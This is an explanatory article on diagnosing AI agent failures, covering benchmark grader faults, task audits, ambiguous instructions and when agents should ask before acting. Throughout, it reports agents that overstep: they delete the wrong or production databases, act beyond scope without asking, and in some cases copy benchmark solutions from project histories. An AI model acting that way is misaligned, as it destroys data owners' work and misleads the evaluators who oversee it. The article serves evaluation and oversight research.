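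A poor record makes grader errors harder to notice. When the judges did not have the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 runs and Claude Sonnet on 13. GPT-5.5 detected 8 grader errors instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet detected 6 instead of 10, so both were less likely to see that an agent had succeeded.

Because the study sampled only recorded failures, it could not detect false successes, where a grader passes bad work.

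### Separating a bad task from a bad attempt

A label such as "broken task" needs a test, or anyone can apply it to a task that their system found difficult. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, supply one. They gave a written rubric to an auditing agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, which compared each task's instruction with its files, tests and reference solution. The rubric recognises three kinds of fault:

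- *Ambiguity*: the instruction omits or obscures something that a solution needs in order to pass.
- *Faulty tests*: the tests reject good solutions, accept bad ones, or check something the instruction did not request.
- *Environment conflict*: the files, tools or other software contradict the instruction or make it impossible to follow.

An auditor can check the task by imagining giving the instruction to five competent developers who can't see the tests. If most of them would produce solutions that the tests reject, the task is at fault. The same check works outside benchmarks. The auditor imagines giving the instruction to five colleagues who know the job but haven't heard the manager's complaint, and the task is at fault if the complaint would apply to most of their work too.

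Several kinds of failure are still the agent's fault. The agent may misread or forget a clear requirement, or make a mistake unrelated to how clear the instruction was. It may run out of time on a feasible task because it chose an inefficient strategy, or fail to use a standard technique that the instruction didn't need to spell out. Difficulty alone is not a fault in the task, and neither is loose wording if anyone in the field would know which approach to take.

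One task in Terminal-Bench 2 asks the agent to run an old version of Windows in an emulator and let other programs send keystrokes to it. The tests try to connect through a control socket at one exact file path, which isn't in the instruction. An agent could set up a working connection in several other ways and still fail, and its log would look like that of a model that didn't understand emulators. Wang and colleagues tell the auditor not to assume that an incomplete solution is the agent's error, because the missing parts may appear only in the tests.

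The auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults, which no amount of expertise could overcome, in 25.7% of them. Another 15.1% had only minor faults, which a competent developer could get past with some work. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major faults, at 13.2%, followed by coding at 14.1%. The rates for medicine and AI safety each exceeded 41%, and many of the faults in AI safety tasks were in complicated grading.

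These figures come from a model, which reports some faults that aren't there and misses others that are. When reviewers checked 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all major findings, about 19% of tasks would have major faults, but the sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks and may not represent the rest. On Terminal-Bench 2, the model found only 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had independently decided to fix, even with recordings of agents attempting the tasks. Recordings do seem to reduce false alarms. Reviewers fully confirmed 92% of 25 major findings that the model made with them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from real projects. At roughly $0.60 per task without recordings, such an audit is a cheap way to find possible faults, which a person then has to check.

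### Why the audits disagree

An audit of SWE-bench Verified produced a much higher figure. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 of its problems that were audited, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required particular details of the code and so rejected working solutions.

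OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems that a good model fails are more likely to be broken, so this sample does not represent the full set of 500. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, and the true share may be higher because the other 362 problems may have flaws too.

Some algebra shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose that a share *b* of tasks is broken and always produces a recorded failure, and that a system succeeds on a share *s* of the sound tasks. Then

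share of failures that come from broken tasks = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*))

If 10% of tasks are broken and the system solves half of the sound ones, broken tasks account for 18% of its failures. If it solves 95% of the sound ones, they account for 69%. So a recorded failure gives more reason to suspect the task when the system is strong than when it is weak. An investigator starts from a failure, so the share of failures that come from broken tasks matters more than the share of all tasks that are broken. Vendors can fairly use this argument too, but it can't show that a particular task was broken.

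OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* counts 731 tasks in its public set. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a further audit, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A company that sells models benefits when failures turn out to be the benchmark's fault, so other audits of the same set are useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a check of every task and judges 15–24% unsolvable. Wang and colleagues' auditor found major faults in 11.6% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 19.4%, or 31% in total. All three audits found a large problem, and much of the remaining difference may depend on whether an auditor counts a gap as a fault when some competent developers could bridge it.

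Huang, Ma and colleagues' *ProbeAgent* (2026) seems to contradict all this. They classified 940 agent failures and found that 95.0% were substantive, meaning the agent really had not done the work. Only 3.1% were artefacts of the harness and 1.9% of formatting.

The difference comes largely from how they prepared the tasks. ProbeAgent builds new test tasks from existing ones and discards most attempts. For each candidate task, a reference solution has to pass and an agent that does nothing has to fail. A second agent then reviews the instruction against the grader. In 1,451 rounds of building, the first two checks rejected 349 candidates and the review rejected another 638. The most common defect, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 255 rounds, the grader enforced a requirement that the instruction did not state.

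The 95% therefore applies to failures on tasks that passed this filter. People who inspected 20 of the finished environments still found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. These ambiguous formats are compatible with the low rate of format failures, because an agent may happen to choose the format the grader accepts.

Given these results, an investigator can't assume that a recorded failure is real if nobody has tested the task. Once the task has passed checks like these, a broken test is an unlikely explanation that needs specific evidence.

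### Faults in the machine and in its description

Some failures start in the environment where the agent runs. The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers gave one task more memory and limited how many processors another could use, because both could run out of memory and crash. They replaced a live YouTube link with a stored copy of the video. Another task relied on a public protein database, and its reference solution stopped working because the database's contents had changed. According to OpenAI, differences in the operating system or Python version could make tests in the original SWE-bench fail by chance.

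Time limits also need checking. In Huang and colleagues' searches, Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of its runs in one harness and in 12–13% in three others. The tasks were not identical, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who saw only the first harness's results could easily conclude that the model was slow.

An environment can also work perfectly but differ from what people told the agent about it. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent told to inspect a project's history with the program `git`, on a machine that has no `git` and only a snapshot of the files. A false description is more dangerous when, unlike this one, it gives the agent no error message.

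Suppose the firm tells its agent that the old server is a disposable test copy, when it is actually the live one. Deleting a database there could be a sound decision given that description. The investigator has to establish what the description claimed, what was true, what evidence of the difference reached the model before it acted, and how the model responded. If the server's address contained the word "test" and nothing suggested otherwise, the false description is an environment error. If the agent had just listed customer logins from that morning and deleted the database anyway, it had enough information to stop, which points to a model error, though the false description still contributed.

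A faulty setup may therefore be only part of the explanation for a failure. A developer who reports having misconfigured a test still needs to explain what the model did after the evidence contradicted its instructions.

### Testing the verdict

The quickest test is to run the automatic check on a *reference solution*, a result already known to be good. The firm can restore a copy of the old server, delete `customers_2023` by hand and run the check. If the check reports a failure, either the check or the environment is faulty. The firm should also run the check on an untouched copy, because a check that passes that copy does not measure whether the job was done.

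Huang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for nine environments in which every agent had failed. All nine passed, so the tasks were possible. But a grader can be faulty even when its reference solution passes. The reference solution to the emulator task in Terminal-Bench 2 passes because it uses the exact path that the tests require. Finding that kind of fault takes a second good solution, produced in a different way.

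The investigator can also ask a competent person to attempt the task with the same instruction, tools, permissions and time limit as the agent. The person shouldn't already know what the requester meant. The investigator notes any information or access that the person used and the agent lacked, such as a phone call to the accounts department. One success shows that the task was possible, but not that most competent people would have managed it, so a close case may need several people.

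To check whether the machine is at fault, the investigator repeats the work on a newly built one with the same software versions. A single success by an agent on the new machine proves little, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. A scripted reference solution varies much less, so if it fails on the old machine and passes on the new one, the old machine is probably at fault. The investigator should keep the old machine, since rebuilding it may remove the cause, such as a full disk or an expired credential.

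Successful runs need reading too. An earlier run that passed the check may contain the same mistake without the damage, which would show that the check could not have caught it. Wang and colleagues describe a task that asks for three researchers, where the grader looks for two common Chinese names and never checks the third answer. Another benchmark's answer key wrongly lists a Fra Angelico fresco as made for a royal palace instead of a convent, so a run passes only if it gives the wrong answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that some models had copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks.

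Checking only the failures biases the result in the system's favour. Suppose 100 runs are recorded as 60 successes and 40 failures. At the rate of grader errors that Dong and colleagues found, about four of the failures were really successes, and correcting them raises the success rate to 64%. If 10% of the recorded successes were really failures (a figure invented for illustration), the true rate is 58%, but a vendor that rechecks only the failures will report 64%.

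## Testing the instruction for ambiguity

After confirming that the run failed and that the task was possible, the investigator can examine the instruction. It is easy to blame the process by calling the prompt ambiguous, because almost any sentence has a second reading if someone looks for one after a failure. The investigator therefore needs a definition of ambiguity that some instructions will not meet.

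*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request *underspecified* when the request and the available context together do not determine which actions the user wants. The paper distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of language that lets words and sentences have several meanings. Underspecification also depends on the situation, so the same sentence can be underspecified on one server and clear on another.

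An instruction to an agent has to make the action, the object and the scope clear. In the old database case, "remove" could mean deleting the database or taking it offline, and "the old database" could refer to two objects. The scope is also unclear because the employee didn't say whether to remove the backups as well. The available context includes what the model had in its input and what it could have looked up with its tools before acting, but not what the employee had in mind.

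### Vague wording, conflicts and missing facts

Three other problems look similar in a log but need different repairs.

| Problem | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified instruction | "Remove the old database", with two candidates and nothing to separate them | Several readings remain after every available lookup |
| Vague wording | The same words, but the server holds only one database | The context leaves one reading |
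| Conflicting instructions | The employee names `customers_2023`, but the system prompt forbids deleting customer data | Each instruction is clear, but no action satisfies both |
| Missing fact | "Remove the database that accounts no longer uses" | The instruction settles which object is meant, but somebody has to find out which one that is |

In Anthropic's "cancel my job" incident, the word "my" shows that the user meant their own job. If the computing cluster listed each job's owner and the user had only one job running, the instruction was clear and the agent failed to check a fact. If the user had three jobs running, the instruction didn't specify which one to cancel. If the agent had no way to see who owned a job, the fix is to give it that information, since rewording the request would not help much.

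### Asking independent readers

An investigator who knows which reading caused the damage is a poor judge of how natural the other one was. One outside expert is not enough either. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) found that people who work with software requirements interpreted the same "if A and B, then C" sentences in different ways. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore measure the ambiguity of a rule by how far a panel of "reasonable interpreters" disagrees about whether an action complies with it. The same idea works for an instruction:

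1. List the readings that the context allows. She and colleagues admit a candidate action only if the tool serves the request and the details that should come from the context can be traced to it. On this test `customers_2023` and `customers_archive` both qualify, but a database that nobody would call old does not.
2. Collect what the agent had when it chose, and leave out what it did and what happened next. She and colleagues likewise hide the agent's proposed action from the model that searches for alternatives, so that it neither rationalises that choice nor hunts for a rival to it.
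3. Give this material to several people who know the work but not the requester's intention, and keep them apart. If a reader wants a fact that the agent could have looked up, supply it and note the request.
4. Ask each reader which action they would take if they had to choose, and separately whether they would ask somebody first.
5. Compare the answers with what the system did.

The fourth step has two questions because instructions can fail in two ways. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, separate a reader's doubt from disagreement between readers. If all ten readers hesitate, a competent agent should have noticed the problem. If five confidently choose one database and five confidently choose the other, none of them would think to ask, and giving the agent a way to ask would probably not have saved the archive.

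Suppose the firm recruits two groups of ten readers. One group gets only the names of the databases, because in this version the agent could not find out more. The other group also gets the date somebody last read each database.

| Material | Choose `customers_2023` | Choose `customers_archive` | Would ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Names and dates | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues score disagreement on a case as 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of readers who give one of two answers. A 9 to 1 split scores 0.36, and a 5 to 5 split scores 1, the maximum. These scores are only useful for comparing texts that the same kind of readers have judged on the same cases, so no universal threshold separates clear instructions from ambiguous ones.

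Suppose the agent had the dates and deleted the archive. Nine of ten people with the same material would have deleted `customers_2023` instead, which suggests a model error. If the agent had deleted `customers_2023` and the employee had complained because she meant the archive, the instruction would have been clear but wrong, and a better model would probably have made the same choice.

Competent people split 5 to 5, so the agent's choice of the archive is weak evidence about the quality of the model. It matters more that the agent didn't ask before deleting, when eight of the ten people would have (last column).

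Ten readers can only reveal large differences. If nine of them choose the same reading, the share of competent people who prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If seven do, the range is about 40% to 89%, so the test doesn't establish which reading most people would choose.

Using language models to simulate readers may help an investigator find interpretations they have missed, but simulated readers can't replace people in a disputed case. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues compared simulated readers with real ones, 30 for each of 20 university speech policies, and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a text was worked much worse. When policies were written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the model's ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the right order.

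### What agents do with vague instructions

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of an instruction matters. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of routine software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

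For each family, Ji and colleagues kept the environment, the tools and the correct action fixed and changed only the instruction. They varied how clear the intended action was and how certain the target was, with four levels each. Descriptions of the target ranged from a unique full name to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects. They also varied the potential damage between two levels, a contained system and a shared or production system where a mistake would spread. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts overall.

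The agents worked in isolated containers and did not have to ask for permission. A script compared the state of the environment before and after each run. A run was a *safe success* if the agent did what was intended and nothing more. Acting on the wrong object, or more broadly than necessary, counted as overstepping.

| Property of the instruction | Runs where the agent acted | Safe successes among those runs |
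|---|---|---|
| Target: fully named → vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Intended action: clearest → vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Potential damage: contained → far-reaching | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

The fall from 67.9% to 8.6% is partly due to the test's design. The vaguest prompts don't specify which of several objects the user wants, and the script accepts only one, so even an excellent guesser would usually fail. The fall shows how much a requester gains by naming the target, but it is limited evidence about the agents. The column beside it is more informative about them, since they still acted in 59.5% of runs when the target was vaguest. They were also about as willing to act when a mistake could spread to a production system.

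Even when the prompt fully named the target, agents overstepped in nearly a third of the runs in which they acted. Some of those prompts were vague about the intended action, so the model may not be to blame for every overstep. The kind of task also mattered. When the task was to change one object, such as a branch or a stored file, agents exceeded the scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the area. The rate was 60% for tasks that controlled deployments and traffic, and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. In these areas an agent often has to edit shared settings that affect more than the object in the request, so even a request that names its object precisely can leave the scope unclear.

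Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness:

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, among runs that acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
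| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the rate of violations as 55.8% to 67.8% "of runs", but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the rate was 27.0% to 46.3%. The choice of denominator also changes how the models rank. DeepSeek-v4 has one of the lowest rates among runs in which the agent acted but the highest rate over all runs, because it almost never stopped to ask.

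Codex-5.1-mini was tested in two harnesses. It asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Since the model was the same, the harness accounts for much of how often it asks. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because the Codex harness makes asking an explicit option and OpenCode does not, but they did not test that explanation.

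They also recommend harnesses with a built-in way to ask. Their figures support this less than one might expect, because the model overstepped about equally often in both harnesses (32.6% and 32.2%) and had fewer safe successes in Codex. The additional questions seem to have replaced safe successes and dry runs rather than wrong actions. Some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses where asking would have been better, but how many can't be determined from the published totals.

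These rates do not predict how often agents fail at work. Ji and colleagues point out that their systems were simplified, that nobody had to confirm an action, and that real operators' background knowledge would often identify the target. The script may also occasionally reject a defensible alternative. Two of the three models were small and inexpensive, so larger models might have been more careful.

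A test of larger models suggests that size is not the main explanation. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, which made acting right in one and wrong in the other. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. They correctly refused or asked no more often when the task would change something (58.5%) than when it only required a report (61.8%). In pairs with an ambiguous action, Claude Opus 4.7 handled both tasks correctly half of the time and GPT-5.5 a third of the time.

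Liu and colleagues tested ambiguous actions, missing details and conflicting instructions separately, and the differences in their results support investigating them separately too. The models got both halves right in 33% of the pairs with conflicting instructions, compared with 61% of the pairs where a tool was missing or failed. Liu and colleagues also describe agents that cancelled a flight before checking whether a replacement was available, and only then reported the problem. An investigator who read only the final message could think such an agent had stopped before acting.

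### When the missing detail is in a question

An underspecified question can waste the work of an agent that searches and writes reports, even though such agents rarely delete anything. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 176 cases, the researcher's last version of a question contained information that the original lacked. The most common omission was scope, such as a time period or a population (45%), followed by precise terminology (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

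They then removed such details from questions in three benchmarks, gave both versions to three research agents, and scored each answer against what the complete question required. With all the details removed, scores fell by 26% to 65%. Citation accuracy did not change significantly where it could be measured, so a reviewer who checked only the sources would have missed the drop.

One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of the operation, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin disease made no difference, because the agent covered severe cases anyway. That omission would therefore not count as a contributing factor.

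Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' responses to incomplete questions into three categories, which also suit the record of a failed run:

- *Ask*: the agent asks the user for clarification instead of answering.
- *Assume*: it recognises the gap, states an assumption and continues.
- *Unaware*: it continues without any sign of having noticed the gap.

*Unaware* was the most common response for every agent. When all the details were missing, its share ranged from 48% to 93% across agents and benchmarks. GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of these cases, and the other two agents in 2% or fewer.

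In three of the four conditions, runs where the agent stated an assumption (*assume*) lost more quality than runs where it missed the gap (*unaware*). This is probably because agents notice the more serious gaps, so it does not show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Stating an assumption lets the user correct it, provided they see it before the agent acts on it. The study covers only three agents, none of them a closed commercial research product.

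The label *unaware* describes only the record, so a model given that label may still have been able to notice the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the models typically did so more than 95% of the time, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases.

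An investigator can try the same comparison by giving the model its original input and asking which databases "the old database" could mean. If the model names both, it could at least recognise the ambiguity when prompted. The investigator should treat this result with some caution, because the question suggests there is a second reading, and Su and Cardie found that models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous.

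### Whether ambiguity clears the model

Suppose the readers split 5 to 5 and the firm accepts that its instruction was underspecified. The model may still be at fault. The agent had listed both databases, so it had evidence that the phrase could mean either one, and it could have stopped without deleting anything. No model could have known which database the employee meant, as the vendor may argue in the model's defence, but the agent didn't need to know that to recognise the risk of deleting the wrong one.

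She and colleagues go further and count it as an error whenever an agent commits to one of several open readings without clarification. Applied to every step, this rule would count almost all useful work as an error, because most instructions leave something open. An agent told to "tidy the report", for example, must choose a font size without asking. She and colleagues limit the problem in practice by checking only actions that change something outside the agent. For assigning fault, a narrower rule seems better. A guess under an underspecified instruction is a model error if the model had evidence of more than one plausible reading, a wrong guess would be hard to undo, and the model had a workable alternative such as asking or stopping. Whether a question is worth the delay depends on the stakes, but it almost always is when a wrong guess could damage a database that has no backup.

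The readers can also check this judgement. If eight of ten would have asked, the agent was less careful than competent people with the same information. It is hard to fault the agent for going ahead if only one would have asked. If the tool that lists databases had returned only the archive, the model would have had no evidence of a second candidate, so its guess would have been reasonable. The incomplete list would then be an environment error.

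In the firm's case, the underspecified instruction therefore contributed to the failure, and the agent's decision to delete on a guess was a model error, unless the investigation of the training rewards shows that the agent was trained to finish tasks regardless of the consequences. The firm should name its databases properly in future, but it still has reason to complain to the vendor.

People may also blame ambiguity for a failure when the instruction was hardly ambiguous. Ji and colleagues present the PocketOS deletion as a case of underspecification because the instruction did not enforce the limit to the test environment. But the agent reportedly also had a rule against unrequested destructive commands. If ten readers were given that rule and a routine task in a test environment, probably none would delete the production database. A more explicit limit might still have helped, but even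 without one, deletion was not a reasonable reading of the instruction.

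## Checking whether the system could ask

Whether the agent should have asked about the old database depends partly on whether it had a *clarification channel*, a working way for a system to question someone who can answer before it acts. The firm's approval screen was not one, because the colleague who clicked yes did not know which database the employee meant.

The firm and the vendor may still disagree about whether the firm's agent could have asked. Both can be right if the firm means that no rule forbade questions and the vendor means that nobody would have received them. Asking is a real option only if five conditions hold, and each leaves its own evidence.

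| Condition | Where to look | How it could fail in the firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| A channel existed | The harness's list of tools, and its way of handling a message that contains no command | The approval screen accepts only yes or no |
| The instructions permitted its use | The complete system prompt of that session, with everything the harness and other files added | The prompt tells the agent to finish without consulting anyone |
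| Someone able to answer was there in time | Timestamps, staff rotas and response times to earlier questions | The question reaches a colleague who doesn't know what the accounts department uses |
| Asking did not count as failure | The grader's rules, and the developer's description of the training | A run that ends in a question scores no better than one that did nothing |
| The system could hold its action | Timeout settings, and the order of events in the log | The agent asks, gets no reply within a minute and deletes the archive |

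An agent with no channel for asking questions can usually still end its run and report why it stopped. This is a slow way to ask, and it works only if somebody reads the report and the harness doesn't simply restart the job.

A log can also contain a question even though the agent had no working channel. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that GPT-6 Astra tends to ask "non-blocking" questions, meaning it keeps working while it waits for a reply. This is sensible for a question about a report's title, but it would not have saved the archive if the delete command had run before the reply arrived. The investigator therefore has to compare the times of the question, the answer and the action.

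### Instructions for and against asking

Some developers tell their agents not to ask questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for a model released in August 2025, offers a sample prompt for developers who want more autonomy: "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The prompt also tells the agent not to ask people to confirm its assumptions, because it can "always adjust later". An agent can revise a draft later, but it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup. The guide also recommends a much lower threshold of uncertainty for consulting the user before a payment or a deletion than before a search. An operator who copied the prompt but ignored this advice would create a fault in the process.

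The guide also reproduces a prompt for GPT-5 in which Cursor, the maker of the coding tool, told the agent that it should "almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan". Cursor's reason was that its editor shows code changes as proposals that the user can reject. That reason doesn't apply to a command that takes effect on a server immediately. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also ran in Cursor, but on a Claude model, so the GPT-5 prompt doesn't show what instructions that agent had.

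OpenAI's current models need less encouragement to ask. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question when the answer could change the result, and that it may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. The sample prompts for GPT-6 therefore encourage the agent to act, within limits. One instructs it to proceed on its own unless a step is "clearly destructive or irreversible". Another instructs it to finish all the authorised work before asking, so that the person approves a concrete result, and adds that it needs no permission for anything the task strongly implies.

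An agent with both prompts could interpret the request about the old database in two ways. It might stop because deletion is destructive, following the first prompt, or it might follow the second and conclude that the employee had already given permission by asking for the removal. She had authorised the deletion of one database, but the agent didn't know which. Rules about permission don't settle whether an agent may ask what an instruction means, so an investigator should look for wording on both. OpenAI's guidance for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, advised developers of coding agents to state explicitly when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help. If the firm's prompt doesn't state this, the firm can hardly claim that it told the agent to ask.

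Anthropic's public guidance is similar. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions, where the company would probably want to approve any cancellations first. Two unofficial sources reproduce more specific wording from Claude Code's prompts. In *Executing Actions with Care*, the agent may freely take local, reversible actions but should check with the user before an action that is hard to reverse, because a pause does little harm and an unwanted action can do a lot. A user can change this default by asking for more autonomy.

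Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes a different passage, which tells the agent that the user is not watching and cannot answer during the task, so the agent should go ahead with reversible actions and stop only for destructive ones or real changes of scope. Milco found the passage on a personal machine set to manual approval and suspected that business accounts might not receive it.

If Milco's account is accurate, the fault was in the harness, because the agent's prompt said the user was unavailable when the user was in fact available. The account also suggests that two customers of the same product can have different prompts at the same time, so a copy from a colleague's computer can't replace the prompt from the failed session.

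Who is responsible for a missing question depends partly on the wording of the prompt. If the prompt forbade all questions, its author is responsible for the agent's failure to ask, though perhaps not for the agent's decision to delete instead of stopping. If the prompt made an exception for destructive actions, as the current samples do, an agent that deleted one of two plausible databases without asking broke its instructions. That points to a model error, as long as the other conditions held.

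### Reasons to let an agent run unattended

A firm can have good reasons for not wanting an agent to ask questions. Anthropic argues that agents are valuable because they can work independently. Someone who starts a long data migration in the evening doesn't want to find the next morning that the agent stopped after ten minutes to ask about a file name. Cursor found that even occasional requests for clarification unnecessarily interrupted longer tasks.

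A system can also ask its questions at a better time. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes Plan Mode, a feature of Claude Code that shows the user the whole plan before acting, so that the user can edit it and approve it all in one step. Anthropic introduced it because tasks with dozens of actions produce so many approval requests that people sometimes stop paying attention to them. In the firm's case, a plan that named `customers_archive` might have prevented the loss if the employee had seen it, but it would have helped much less on the screen of the colleague in the meeting.

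If the system had no way to ask questions during the run, the process isn't necessarily at fault. That depends on how much a question would have disrupted the work and how much harm a wrong guess could do.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong guess, and *C* the cost of asking, including any delay. If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the cost is *C*. The agent should therefore ask when

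*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the agent's guess about which database is the old one is 80% likely to be right, deleting the wrong one would cost $10,000, and asking would take $20 of the employee's time. The expected loss from guessing is 0.20 × $10,000 = $2,000, so the agent should ask. Guessing would be cheaper only if the agent were more than 99.8% sure.

Now suppose the employee is unreachable until Monday, and the delay would cost $3,000. Guessing is then cheaper than asking, but the agent has other options. It could take the likelier database offline without deleting it. If restoring access after a wrong guess costs $500, the expected loss is 0.20 × $500 = $100. It could also announce which database it intends to delete and wait a day. If somebody has a 70% chance of noticing a wrong choice in time, the expected loss is 0.20 × 0.30 × $10,000 = $600.

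| Option | Expected cost if a question costs $20 | Expected cost if a question costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the likelier database now | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Ask and wait for the answer | $20 | $3,000 |
| Take it offline and delete it later | $100 | $100 |
| State the assumption, then wait a day | $600 | $600 |

The last two rows leave out the cost of keeping the old server running a little longer, which the firm should add. They also apply only if the harness lets the agent take those actions. If the developer gives the agent only a delete command for the job, it can't choose the cheapest option.

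An investigator has to estimate *p* and *L* from what was known before the failure. The panel of independent readers can provide an estimate of *p*. If five out of ten competent people would have picked the other database, the chance of a wrong guess was about 50% and the expected loss was $5,000. *L* depends largely on whether a backup existed.

The agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for *p*. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) cites earlier research that found agents systematically overconfident. An agent that wrongly considers itself 99.9% sure would calculate an expected loss of $10 and decide against asking a $20 question. A fixed rule that the harness must stop before any deletion avoids relying on the model's estimate, which may be badly wrong.

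### What happens when agents can ask

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested how far questions can make up for a vague request. They had GPT-5 rewrite descriptions of software problems from SWE-bench Verified to leave out certain kinds of information, such as error messages. Before a coding agent began work, a separate model could send one set of questions to a simulated user, played by GPT-5 with access to the full description. They then ran the project's tests to check whether the agent had solved the problem. One of the question-writing models was CLARITI, a small model they had trained to ask about things that affect success and that a user is likely to know.

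| Who asked | Questions per task | Answerable | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full description | 0 | | 41.6% |

The test covered 250 tasks, so CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three tasks, which means little. But CLARITI needed about two fifths fewer questions. Both recovered most of the success lost to the vague descriptions. Even with the full description, though, the agent failed 58.4% of the tasks, so a failure after a vague request is weak evidence that a question would have prevented it.

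Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, found a smaller benefit in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They added a small model that looks at the result of each action and decides whether to put a question to the customer. In training, they rewarded a question according to how much the answer raised the model's estimate of the customer's true goal:

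reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

They divided both terms by the length of the goal so that long goals did not distort the comparison. Not asking scored zero, and a question scored below zero if its answer made the true goal seem less likely. With this model, the average success of five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The model asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps overall. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success fell slightly, to 23.0%.

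The gain was 5.4 percentage points on the airline tasks but only 1.4 on the shop tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a 5.4-point gain is fewer than three extra successes per agent. Deng, Li and colleagues also gave one of the agents the customer's complete request from the start. Its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18%, so missing information explained few of its failures.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) measured whether an agent can tell a vague request from a clear one, which neither earlier experiment shows. It tested small Qwen2.5 models on 1,952 questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question was about a company's loss in one of two years, without specifying which. The table below gives the results for the seven-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how closely the final answers matched the correct ones, where 1 is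 a perfect match.

| Method | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Prompt to ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
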